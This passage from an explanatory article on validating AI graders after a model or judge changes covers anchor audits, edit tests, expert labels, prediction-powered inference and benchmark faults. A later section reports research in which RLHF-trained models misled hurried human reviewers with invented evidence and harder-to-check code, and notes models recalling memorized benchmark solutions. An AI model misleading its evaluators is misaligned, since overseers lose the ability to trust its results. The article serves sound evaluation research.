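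The remaining cell, a new model's score on the old problems, would be of little use. If all 19 faulty problems had answer keys that rejected correct answers, a model that solved every problem would score only 31 out of 50, or 62%. A model that still made mistakes could score nearly as high, so the old set would hide most of the difference between the two. When a revision corrects known errors, the reliable comparison is between both models' scores on the corrected problems.

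## How can work of known quality test the new grader?

Crossed scoring could not show whether the new judge favours the new model or credits good work that the old judge missed, because the four pass rates only record the judges' decisions. If the report-writing team also knows which reports are acceptable, it can count each judge's mistakes. It can keep a fixed set of reports of known quality, edit reports so that it knows whether the verdict should change, or ask experts to label a sample.

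### Rescoring an anchor set

An *anchor set* is a fixed set of work, ideally of known quality, that a team rescores whenever it changes the grader. Because the work stays the same, any change in its scores comes from the grader or from chance.

Zhang and Yang, who compared old and new versions of judges on research proposals, used their 48 anchors to design an audit for a new judge. The old and new judges both score the anchors, ideally more than once, which takes roughly 200 calls. The team then asks three questions in a fixed order.

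| Question | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge stopped telling proposals apart? | It gives more than half of the anchors the same score, or the gap between clean and flawed anchors is below 0.30 | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order of the proposals changed? | The two judges' rankings agree less than either judge's ranking agrees with its own on a second pass | Rescore the work with the new judge, or keep the old one |
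| Has only the scale moved? | The judges give different pass/fail results for more than 10% of the anchors | Calibrate, by using the anchors to convert old scores to the new scale |

As before, the gap between clean and flawed anchors is measured in units of the spread within each group. The second row requires repeated scoring to account for chance variation.

Asking the questions in this order keeps a team from applying a remedy that cannot work. A team that looked only at the average shift might convert the scores in all three cases, but conversion helps only when the scale has moved.

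The report-writing team would have to adapt the audit slightly. A judge that only passes or fails reports always gives at least half of them the same verdict, so it would nearly always trigger the test for a collapsed scale. The team should instead ask its judge for a score, say from 0 to 10, and apply the pass mark afterwards.

### The audit on two later changes of judge

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds by convention and wrote them down formally only after they had data from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral judges, so success on those judges would prove little. The researchers then fixed the thresholds and applied them to two pairs of commercial models whose data had not influenced the choice. Each audit took 288 calls, because both judges in a pair scored each of the 48 anchors three times.

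| | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift on the anchors | Stricter by 0.45 SD | More lenient by 0.42 SD |
| Gap between clean and flawed anchors | 3.52, then 3.11 | 1.78, then 2.12 |
| Anchors whose pass/fail result changed | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Recommended action | Calibrate | Calibrate |

Both new judges could still tell clean proposals from flawed ones, so the audit did not recommend withholding either. To check the diagnosis for the GPT pair, Zhang and Yang had both versions score 220 other proposals. The versions differed on 33% of pass/fail results, which confirmed that the scale had moved. A conversion fitted to the anchors reduced this share to 19%. It didn't change which proposals ranked in the top 30%, because it preserves the order of the scores. Nobody rescored a larger set for the DeepSeek pair, so we don't know whether a conversion would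 have helped there.

This is a weak test of the audit because the rule that Zhang and Yang fixed in advance covered a collapse of the scale and changed pass/fail results, but not a change of order. Their figures suggest that a check for changed order would have flagged the GPT pair. On a measure where 1 means identical rankings, the two versions agreed with each other at 0.85 on the anchors, while each agreed with itself at 0.89 and 0.92. A team following the full table would have rescored the work instead of calibrating. The change of order would also explain why 19% of the pass/fail results still differed after calibration.

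### Why anchors can mislead

The size of a shift on the anchors doesn't reliably predict its size on ordinary work. Gemma's shift was 0.30 SD on the anchors but only 0.11 SD on the larger pool, while the GPT pair's was 0.45 SD on the anchors and 0.73 SD on the larger pool. Half of the anchors were proposals chosen for being clean or flawed, so they don't represent the mix that a judge normally scores.

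Calibrating on unsuitable anchors can be worse than not calibrating. The old Gemma had given all the anchors scores between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to show how its low scores correspond to the new Gemma's. Zhang and Yang fitted each of five kinds of conversion to 40 anchors and used them to predict the new Gemma's scores for the other proposals. The conversions had average errors of 1.20 to 1.37 points, compared with 1.01 points when the old scores were used unchanged.

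When the judge was working properly, about 24 anchors were enough to reach the same diagnosis as the full set, provided they included fixed numbers of clean and flawed proposals. In 62% of random draws of eight anchors, the gap between clean and flawed proposals could not be calculated. The gap was also an unreliable sign of Mistral's collapse. When Zhang and Yang repeatedly resampled the anchors, it fell below 0.30 only about half of the time, whereas the share of proposals with the same score, 93%, was far above its threshold. They recommend checking any result close to a threshold on a larger set of anchors.

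With so few anchors, a team can detect a serious fault in a grader but cannot measure its error rates. If the report-writing team had 12 unacceptable reports among its anchors and the new judge passed 4 of them, the 95% interval for its false-pass rate would run from about 10% to 65%, which includes the old judge's 10%.

A larger problem is that the team's anchors are old. If they are all reports by the old model and other writers, the team can use them to detect a change in the judge, but not to tell whether its errors now favour the new model. The team should therefore add reports from each new model and keep the old anchors so that it can compare successive judges.

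The anchors also need to match the judge's task, since the Mistral judge collapsed on proposals but not on code. No one has tested the audit on a switch to another developer's judge. Zhang and Yang found such a switch to be at least as disruptive as an update, and in their data it changed between 40% and 77% of the top 30%.

### Edits that should and should not change the verdict

A team can test a grader on new work without first finding out how good each report is. The team makes a small edit to a report and checks whether the edit affects the verdict as it should. An edit that only changes the layout should leave the verdict the same, but one that adds a serious error to an acceptable report should change the verdict from pass to fail.

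*A Judge Should Know What Changed* defines a measure for each kind of edit:

S = the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not change it

R = the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that should change it

S measures *invariance* and R measures *sensitivity*. Most research on judge bias measures only invariance, for example by checking whether a judge's verdict changes when an answer is longer or has more bullet points. A judge that passes every answer gets a perfect score on this test because its verdict never changes.

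The paper proves that neither measure limits the other, because S and R depend on separate sets of edits. For any two numbers s and r between 0 and 1, a judge could keep its verdict with probability s after a harmless edit and change it with probability r after a harmful one, so every combination of S and R is possible. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. S and R average 0.5 for each judge, although neither judge responds to quality, so a team should look at the two numbers separately.

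The proof only shows that such judges could exist, so the researchers also tested whether real judges notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened a claim's scope, changing "The policy may have cut delays in two cities" to "The policy may have cut delays in cities". Others made the claim more confident, as in "The policy cut delays in two cities". The harmless edits changed the format, the tone or the order of the clauses.

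An edit belongs in the sensitivity test only if it changes what the verdict should be. Having a language model decide that would test models against models, so three people labelled 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited. The majority judged that 246 of the 288 edits meant to exaggerate a claim did so. Only 96 of the 190 edits meant to be harmless were kept, so even edits that look harmless need checking. The researchers dropped two kinds of edit entirely, padding and added detail, because people disagreed about whether they changed the claim.

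A judge that changes its verdict at the slightest difference will have a high R and a low S. To compare judges fairly, the researchers asked each one for a graded score and set the cut-offs themselves so that every judge had an S of at least 0.90. On average, the seven judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits (S = 0.945) but changed them after only 31.9% of edits that exaggerated a claim (R = 0.319).

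R varied widely between judges, from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven were more sensitive to wider scope (0.383 on average) than to greater confidence (0.262). They were least sensitive to the removal of a hedge such as "may", which changed the verdict only 21% of the time. The seven were mostly small or inexpensive models, so the most capable judges might do better. Some judges may also have detected the exaggeration but not rated it serious enough to change the verdict.

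The report-writing team could make both kinds of edit to its new model's reports. It could add a misquoted source to reports that experts have accepted and the new judge has passed, then count how many still pass. It could also rewrite the new model's reports in the old model's style without changing their content. If many of them then failed, the judge would be rewarding the new model's style. Such edits are one of the few direct tests for a co-adapted grader, though planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own. The results also don't measure how many of the model's reports are acceptable.

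### Agreement with public labels

A quicker way to validate a new grader is to measure how often it agrees with the labels in a public dataset. This can be weak evidence, because the surface form of answers can predict the labels better than chance. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* examined five public sets, four of which involve choosing the better of two answers. On those four, predictors that used only surface form matched between 55% and 67% of the labels, while guessing would match 50%.

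On MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes, the predictors matched 67.4%. A grader that agreed with 70% of those votes would have shown little ability beyond judging by appearance. RewardBench limits the length of the preferred answers to prevent this, but the limit overcorrects, so choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7% of the pairs. RM-Bench did best, with only 54.7%, probably because it includes each answer in several styles.

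A team can run the same check on its own labels. If a predictor based on length and formatting agrees with the labels nearly as often as the new grader does, the grader's agreement is weak evidence that it judges quality well.

### Blind expert labels

The most direct test is to have experts label a random sample of the current model's reports as acceptable or not, without knowing which model wrote a report or whether a judge passed it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* proposes a strict version for individual sentences. Three people label each sentence without seeing the others' labels, and the majority decides. The sentences appear in random order, each with its evidence beside it.

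The experts should label the old reports mixed in with the new ones, in case their standards shift. The sample also has to include reports that the judge failed, because labels for passing reports alone can't show how much good work the judge rejects.

Suppose the experts label 200 reports from each model.

| | Old reports, old grader | New reports, new grader |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable reports | 80 | 88 |
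| Acceptable reports that pass | 72 | 81 |
| Unacceptable reports | 120 | 112 |
| Unacceptable reports that pass | 12 | 39 |
| All reports that pass | 84 (42%) | 120 (60%) |

The score rose by 18 points, but the share of acceptable reports rose only from 40% to 44%. Of the 36 additional reports that passed, 9 are acceptable and 27 are unacceptable. If the team sends every passing report to clients, the share of unacceptable reports among those sent has risen from 14% to 33%.

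The labels also give the new judge's error rates on the new model's work. It passes 81 of the 88 acceptable reports, a true-pass rate of 92%, and 39 of the 112 unacceptable ones, a false-pass rate of 35%. To check whether the judge favours the new model, the team has it score the old reports, which the experts have already labelled. If it passes 42 of the 120 unacceptable old reports, also 35%, it is equally lenient to both models. If it passes only 17, its false-pass rate is 14% on the old model's work and 35% on the new model's. That 21-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it would be hard to explain by chance.

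The other explanation for a large interaction was that the old judge had missed good new work. In that case, 57.5% of the new reports would have been acceptable. The experts accepted 44% of them, with a margin of about 7 points, so that explanation doesn't fit.

### How many labels does the team need?

The labels are less informative about the 4-point gain itself. For n labels per model, the 95% margin of error of the difference between the two shares is

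1.96 × √[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.44 × 0.56) / n]

With n = 200, the margin of error is 9.7 points, so the true change is between a loss of about 6 points and a gain of about 14. The team can't claim that the model has improved, but it can rule out that 18 more reports in every hundred are now acceptable.

To find how many labels would make the interval just exclude zero, we set the margin equal to 0.04 and solve for n:

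n = 1.96² × 0.4864 / 0.04² ≈ 1,170

The team would need about 1,200 labels for each model. Even then, if the true gain is 4 points, the interval would exclude zero only about half of the time, because a new sample is as likely to show a gain below 4 points as above it. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, called 80% *power*. To reach that, the team would replace 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84 in the formula, which raises n to about 2,400 per model, or 4,800 labels in total.

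Larger gains take far fewer labels to confirm. If the retraining had raised the share of acceptable reports from 40% to 62.5%, as in the scenario where only the work changed, about 75 labels per model would give the same 80% chance of detecting it. A team could therefore start with a modest sample and collect thousands of labels only if it needs to know whether a small gain is real.

### Combining a few labels with many grader scores

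Expert labels are expensive and judge scores are cheap, so an evaluation may have many scores but few labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how using the scores to make up for the missing labels replaces an imprecise estimate with a biased one.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses both. The team has experts label a random sample of reports, and has the judge score that sample and a much larger set of unlabelled reports from the same model. The estimated share of acceptable reports is

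q = y + λ × (P − p)

where y is the share of the labelled sample that the experts accepted, p is the judge's pass rate on that sample, and P is its pass rate on the larger set. The constant λ sets how much weight the judge's scores get.

The judge's scores help correct for an unlucky sample. Suppose the experts accept 44% of 200 new reports, and the judge passes 60% of those reports and 62% of another 10,000. The sample was probably slightly worse than the model's usual work. With a λ of about 0.6, the estimate rises from 44% to about 45.2%. The judge's leniency doesn't inflate the estimate, because it raises both of the judge's pass rates equally and the formula uses only their difference. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, adding more judge scores therefore makes the estimate more precise without adding bias.

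Fiedler gives the best value of λ for pass-or-fail verdicts, which in our notation is approximately

λ = q(1 − q) × (t − f) / [P(1 − P)]

A judge that passes good and bad reports at the same rate has t − f = 0, so λ is also zero and the estimate uses only the experts' labels. The correction from earlier sections fails with such a judge.

How many labels the method saves depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the experts'. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives a formula for planning a study. If the team would need n\* labels without a judge, and the judge scores N reports, it needs

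n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n\* − ρ²/N)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. With n\* = 200, ρ² = 0.7 and N = 2,000, only 65 labels are necessary. As N grows, n falls towards n\* × (1 − ρ²) but never below it, so a weak judge saves little however many reports it scores. In Kim's example with n\* = 100, doubling N from 200 to 400 reduces the number of labels from 33 to 25 if ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if it is 0.1.

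For the report-writing team, ρ² is about 0.33 with the new judge and would be about 0.63 with the old judge, if the old judge's error rates are the same on new reports. The table shows the fewest labels per model the team would need to study the 4-point gain, assuming unlimited judge scores.

| Judge scores used | Interval just excludes zero | 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| New judge | 800 | 1,600 |
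| Old judge | 440 | 880 |

With the new judge's scores, the team needs about a third fewer labels. An estimate from 200 labels and 10,000 judge scores per model is about as precise as one from 300 labels alone, with a margin of error of about 8 points rather than the roughly 10 points from 200 labels alone. The old judge would reduce the number of labels further because it discriminates better, which is another reason to keep it after the switch.

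The labelled reports must come from the model the team wants to measure, because the judge may make different mistakes on another model's work. But Fiedler notes that when only the judge changes, the team can reuse its labels by having the new judge score the same reports. The team can also add those reports to the anchor set.

In Fiedler's tests, prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model did better than the alternatives but did not always do well. On maths questions, where Gemma and Qwen were almost equally accurate, the judges' raw verdicts put Gemma 4 or 5 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie. The corrected estimates put it 1 point behind, with intervals that included the true difference. On the biology questions, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14 or 15 points instead of the true 4.8. Because the judges were so poor at grading Gemma's answers,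 the estimates depended almost entirely on the labelled sample, which may have been unrepresentative.

A team can also concentrate its labels where the judge is least reliable. Kim considers 1,000 pieces of work divided equally between a kind that the judge predicts well (ρ² = 0.8) and one that it predicts poorly (ρ² = 0.3). The best plan uses 94 labels, 33 on the first kind and 61 on the second. A badly chosen plan needs 195 for the same precision. In Kim's examples, though, the best plan needed at most about 13% fewer labels than labelling both kinds at the same rate, and only about 2% fewer when the judge's reliability differed moderately between kinds.

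All of these plans need an estimate of ρ² before the main labelling begins, usually from a small pilot study. If the pilot overestimates ρ², the team will collect too few labels. An estimate made before the retraining may no longer apply.

The calculations also assume that the experts are always right. Suppose they wrongly reject 5% of acceptable reports and wrongly accept 5% of unacceptable ones. A true gain of 4 points would then look like 3.6, and the team would need about a quarter more labels to detect it. If the new model's style sways the experts too, they will make different mistakes on the two models' reports, and more labels will not remove that bias.

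## Which evidence of better work does not depend on the grader?

The report-writing team's experts accepted 44% of the new reports, against 40% of the old ones, and neither figure depends on the new judge. The team could also ask the model questions with known answers, run the work in tests, check whether the people who need the work accept it, and track what happens to it afterwards. Any of these can help if it isn't wrong whenever the grader is.

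A check is independent of the grader in this sense if it meets three conditions:

- Neither the model's training nor the grader's development has read it. If the team rewords its rubric after seeing which test reports the judge got wrong, good results on those reports no longer show that the judge works on others.
- Its errors have a different cause from the grader's. Liu and colleagues' gold judge failed this condition, because it fell for the same invented policies as the judges used in training.
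- The team sets the pass mark before it sees the results. If experts mark reports out of 10 and the team picks the pass mark afterwards, it can choose whichever mark shows the largest gain.

### Known answers and tests that run the work

A locked test set with trusted answers can meet all three conditions. The team could write 300 factual questions of the kind its reports have to answer, such as how much debt a company had in a given year, and keep them away from both the model and the judge. If the new model gets more of them right, a more lenient judge can't be the reason. But a model can give the right debt figure and still misquote its sources, so the questions don't measure how many reports are acceptable.

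Software allows a more direct check, because hidden tests can run the finished program. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared such tests with a human reading of the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests that the projects' developers had written and the model had not seen. METR staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks. None was ready to be added to the project, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the hidden tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix attempts like these, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers had spent on the tasks.

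The sample was tiny, and METR's staff reviewed the code knowing that an AI had written it. METR (2026) repeated the comparison with better controls. It used SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, in which a model's *patch* (its change to the code) has to pass the project's tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, mixed with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing who had written each one. About half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, even after METR allowed for the reviewers' inconsistency.

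The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% would get 50%. This is the earlier correction, q = (p − f) / (t − f), with a true-pass rate t of 68% and a false-pass rate f of zero. If the maintainers also accepted 10% of bad patches, the corrected figure would be 41%. The 68% comes from 47 patches, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR's error bars don't include that uncertainty.

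On the corrected scale, the test scores averaged 24 points higher than the maintainers' scores. METR also tried a lower pass mark, counting a patch as a success if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The results were similar, so the finding doesn't depend much on the pass mark.

The report-writing team would most like to know whether such a gap grows as models improve, since a constant gap would leave the measured gain intact. The evidence on this is weak. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had led the field on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that the maintainers accepted hardly changed, but many more patches passed the tests and failed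 only on code quality, so the work had improved, though not enough for the maintainers to accept it.

### Acceptance by people who need the work

Acceptance can cover everything that matters to the person accepting the work, including faults that nobody thought to write a test for. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used acceptance where no test could exist. They took the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. For each question, an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days and $3,000 of model use, plus further money for computing. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

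The agents did almost all the engineering unaided, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One author wrote that going from a few failed attempts to a general negative conclusion was "a huge leap". A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

The agents had also sent their drafts to several AI reviewers, which disagreed. The most lenient recommended accepting early drafts, while a reviewer that the agents ran themselves never recommended acceptance. Anyone relying on the lenient reviewer would have thought the research was nearly ready. The harsh reviewer agreed with Kirgis and colleagues, but they point out that it might reject everything. Testing a reviewer on two bad papers gives only a hint of its false-pass rate and no information about its true-pass rate.

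Besides the small sample, the main weakness is that the authors had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of them were also co-authors of the evaluation. Blind conference review, the usual alternative, also has problems. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of getting in, submitting ten gives a 65% chance of at least one acceptance.

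A team that uses human acceptance to compare two models should at least have the same people judge both. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), a study of AI-assisted social science, the same three experts assessed all 280 runs without knowing which version of the system had produced each one, so a change in the panel can't explain a difference between versions. The experts' agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so one expert's verdict on one piece of work is still unreliable.

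### What happens to the work later

The grader has the least influence on later outcomes, such as defects, reversals and releases, and these are often the closest to what the developer wants. But they also depend on much besides the quality of the work.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI coding tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, then compared what the two produced. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

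| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. A team that judged its coding model by commits would report a gain six times as large as one that judged it by releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but their total use in the first three months did not.

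Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review changes and prepare releases, and the tools don't give them more hours for it. They don't claim that most of the extra code was bad, and their data on quality are only indirect. They consider two explanations for the unused apps, low quality and the time users take to find new software, but can't tell which matters more. Because releases depend on human reviewers, they can stay flat while the work improves, or rise because a company has hired more reviewers.

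For the report-writing team, the natural outcome to measure is what clients do with the reports. Suppose the team sends every report that the judge passes, and clients complain about every unacceptable one. By the experts' labels, the complaint rate would rise from 14% to 33%, but the number of acceptable reports that clients receive would also rise, from 72 to 81 out of every 200 written. The team could honestly present either figure, so it should choose beforehand which outcome to use.

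Neither figure is independent of the judge, because the judge determines which reports clients see. More complaints could mean a more lenient judge or a worse model, and clients never see the good reports that the judge failed, so they can't point out those mistakes. The team could avoid this dependence by taking a random sample of all reports before the judge scores them, having an editor prepare each one for the client, and recording how many needed serious correction.

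Missing cases can spoil an outcome measure even in a randomized experiment, because the remaining cases in each group may not be comparable. METR (2026) randomly assigned software developers to do tasks with or without AI and measured how long they took. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of the tasks without AI. Some also said that the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions. METR concluded that its main estimate was "likely a bad proxy" for the tools' real effect.

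### Tests can be wrong too

Hidden tests have their own true-pass and false-pass rates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, with at least six software engineers reviewing each. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the problem description. OpenAI had chosen problems that its o3 model often failed, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty.

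Most of the faults lower the true-pass rate. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, one test loaded a function by a specific name, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

Faults of this kind penalise every model, but not necessarily equally. OpenAI also found that models from three developers could reproduce parts of the problems or their official solutions from memory. A model that has seen the official solution may know the required name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had thought almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them it recalled the software version that introduced the missing detail. Such a model has a higher true-pass rate, and its score can rise because its training data included more of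 the projects' later history.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers who reviewed the benchmark chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

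The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers who audited the benchmark counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the total. Even if the earlier model had failed all of these and the later one had passed them all, they would account for only 34.1 of the 57 points gained. The remaining 23 would have to come from the other tasks. This assumes that the engineers found every broken task, and it doesn't rule out help from memory on the sound ones. Still, if we know how many of a benchmark's tasks are broken, we can calculate a minimum gain, as with the FrontierMath corrections.

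### Reviewers can be persuaded

Human reviewers make different mistakes from a judge model, but training the model they review can change how often they make them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the rewards usually come from a reward model. Reviewers judged the model's responses to reading questions and programming problems with known answers, without knowing which version of the model they were judging. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program.

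| Task and reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Rise in the reviewers' false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Reading, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 24.1 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 18.3 points |

The answers had barely become more accurate, but a team that trusted these reviewers would have concluded that the model had clearly improved. On reading tasks, the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On programming tasks, it wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

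*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-examination published by ICLR Blogposts, casts doubt on how the model came to do this. It found that the training for the reading task had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward a convincing argument but could not check whether it was correct. The re-examination repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, full stories and other fixes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward.

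The criticism is serious, and the original results are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. But the critics re-ran only one of the three set-ups and had no people judge the new model's answers. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. And however the original model came about, human reviewers passed more of its wrong answers. For someone choosing a check, the important finding is that reviewers in a hurry can have very different error rates on two models' work.

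More recent evidence on persuasion points the same way. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts matched an AI limited to human writing speed and length. These conversations were meant to persuade, and nobody was checking work for faults, but a reviewer with ten minutes and a long report full of supporting detail is in a somewhat similar position to the people the AI was persuading.

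AI assistance can also make reviewers less independent of one another. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with only one paper can't show that the critique caused the agreement, but if it did, the four ratings provide little more evidence than a single rating would.

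More time and better preparation should help. The trusted answers for Wen's reading questions also came from people, but those people had no time limit, and several of them answered each question. The report-writing team could have its experts open the cited sources and write down what a good report should conclude before they read the model's version. But even careful experts make mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and found 92.3% of the points made by the top-rated human reviewers correct.

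### How a check wears out

A locked test set starts to give biased scores if the team keeps using it to make decisions, even if the model never trains on it. Suppose the team tries 20 new prompts that make no difference, so 40% of the work is acceptable with each. It tests them all on the same 200 locked tasks and adopts the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the highest of 20 independent scores will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above the true value, so the winning prompt will typically seem to reach 46% or 47%. This overestimate is smaller if the prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and with 2,000 tasks it would average at most about 2 points.

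The same thing happens slowly when a team makes one decision a month. Each change kept because the locked score went up is slightly more likely to suit those tasks, and the next change builds on it. After a few years, the tasks have shaped the system much as training data would. Double Ratchet used its test results this way in its rule for undoing harmful changes, and J-Zero did so in its rule for when to stop training, though both did so only lightly.

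The team can keep its test tasks useful for longer by maintaining two sets, one for routine decisions and one that it opens only when it wants to make a claim. It should also record how often it has looked at each set. Eventually it will need new tasks, and it will have to run the old model on those too.

Checks also become less reliable when their answers are public. One of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues used came out after the experiment, so an agent with web access could now look up its findings. In METR's 2025 comparison, the agent found the original developer's solution online in several attempts, which METR had to exclude. Human standards may change as well. METR notes that maintainers' expectations may shift as AI writes and reviews more of their projects' code. If the team suspects such a change, it can slip some old reports in among the new ones and check whether the experts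 still give them the same verdicts.

### Work that no available expert can judge

When nobody can supply a trusted verdict, because the subject is too new or checking would take months, the team can still learn something by planting errors. Suppose it plants 20 errors in a set of reports, and reviewers find 12 of them, along with 30 errors that the model made. If both kinds are equally hard to spot, the reviewers found 60% of each, so the model made about 50 errors and 20 of them remain undetected. But the model's own errors may be harder to find, as they were in Wen's programs, which contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. If reviewers found only 30% of the model's errors, it made 100. The team can also plant good work to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject it. When METR included 47 human patches that the projects had once accepted, its reviewers rejected almost a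 third of them.

If the reports contain forecasts, such as a company's sales next quarter, the team can also save them with a date and mark them when the figures come out. No grader or reviewer influences the result. One forecast can be right by luck, so the team needs many of them. To have an 80% chance of telling a model that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time, it would need about 350 forecasts from each model. The team may have replaced both models before the last answers arrive. The method also leaves out everything in a report that isn't a forecast, including whether the reasoning was any good.

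Finally, a program can sometimes check part of the work exactly. Lean can check a formal proof that few people understand, but it can't confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so somebody still has to read the statement. In a report, a program can check that every quotation appears word for word in its source and that the sums add up, but not that the source was worth quoting. Progress on the checked part may also overstate progress on the whole. Suppose 40 of every 100 old reports are acceptable, 30 contain a misquotation, and half of those 30 also have another serious fault. A new model that never misquotes but otherwise performs the same would raise the share of acceptable reports only from 40% to 55%.
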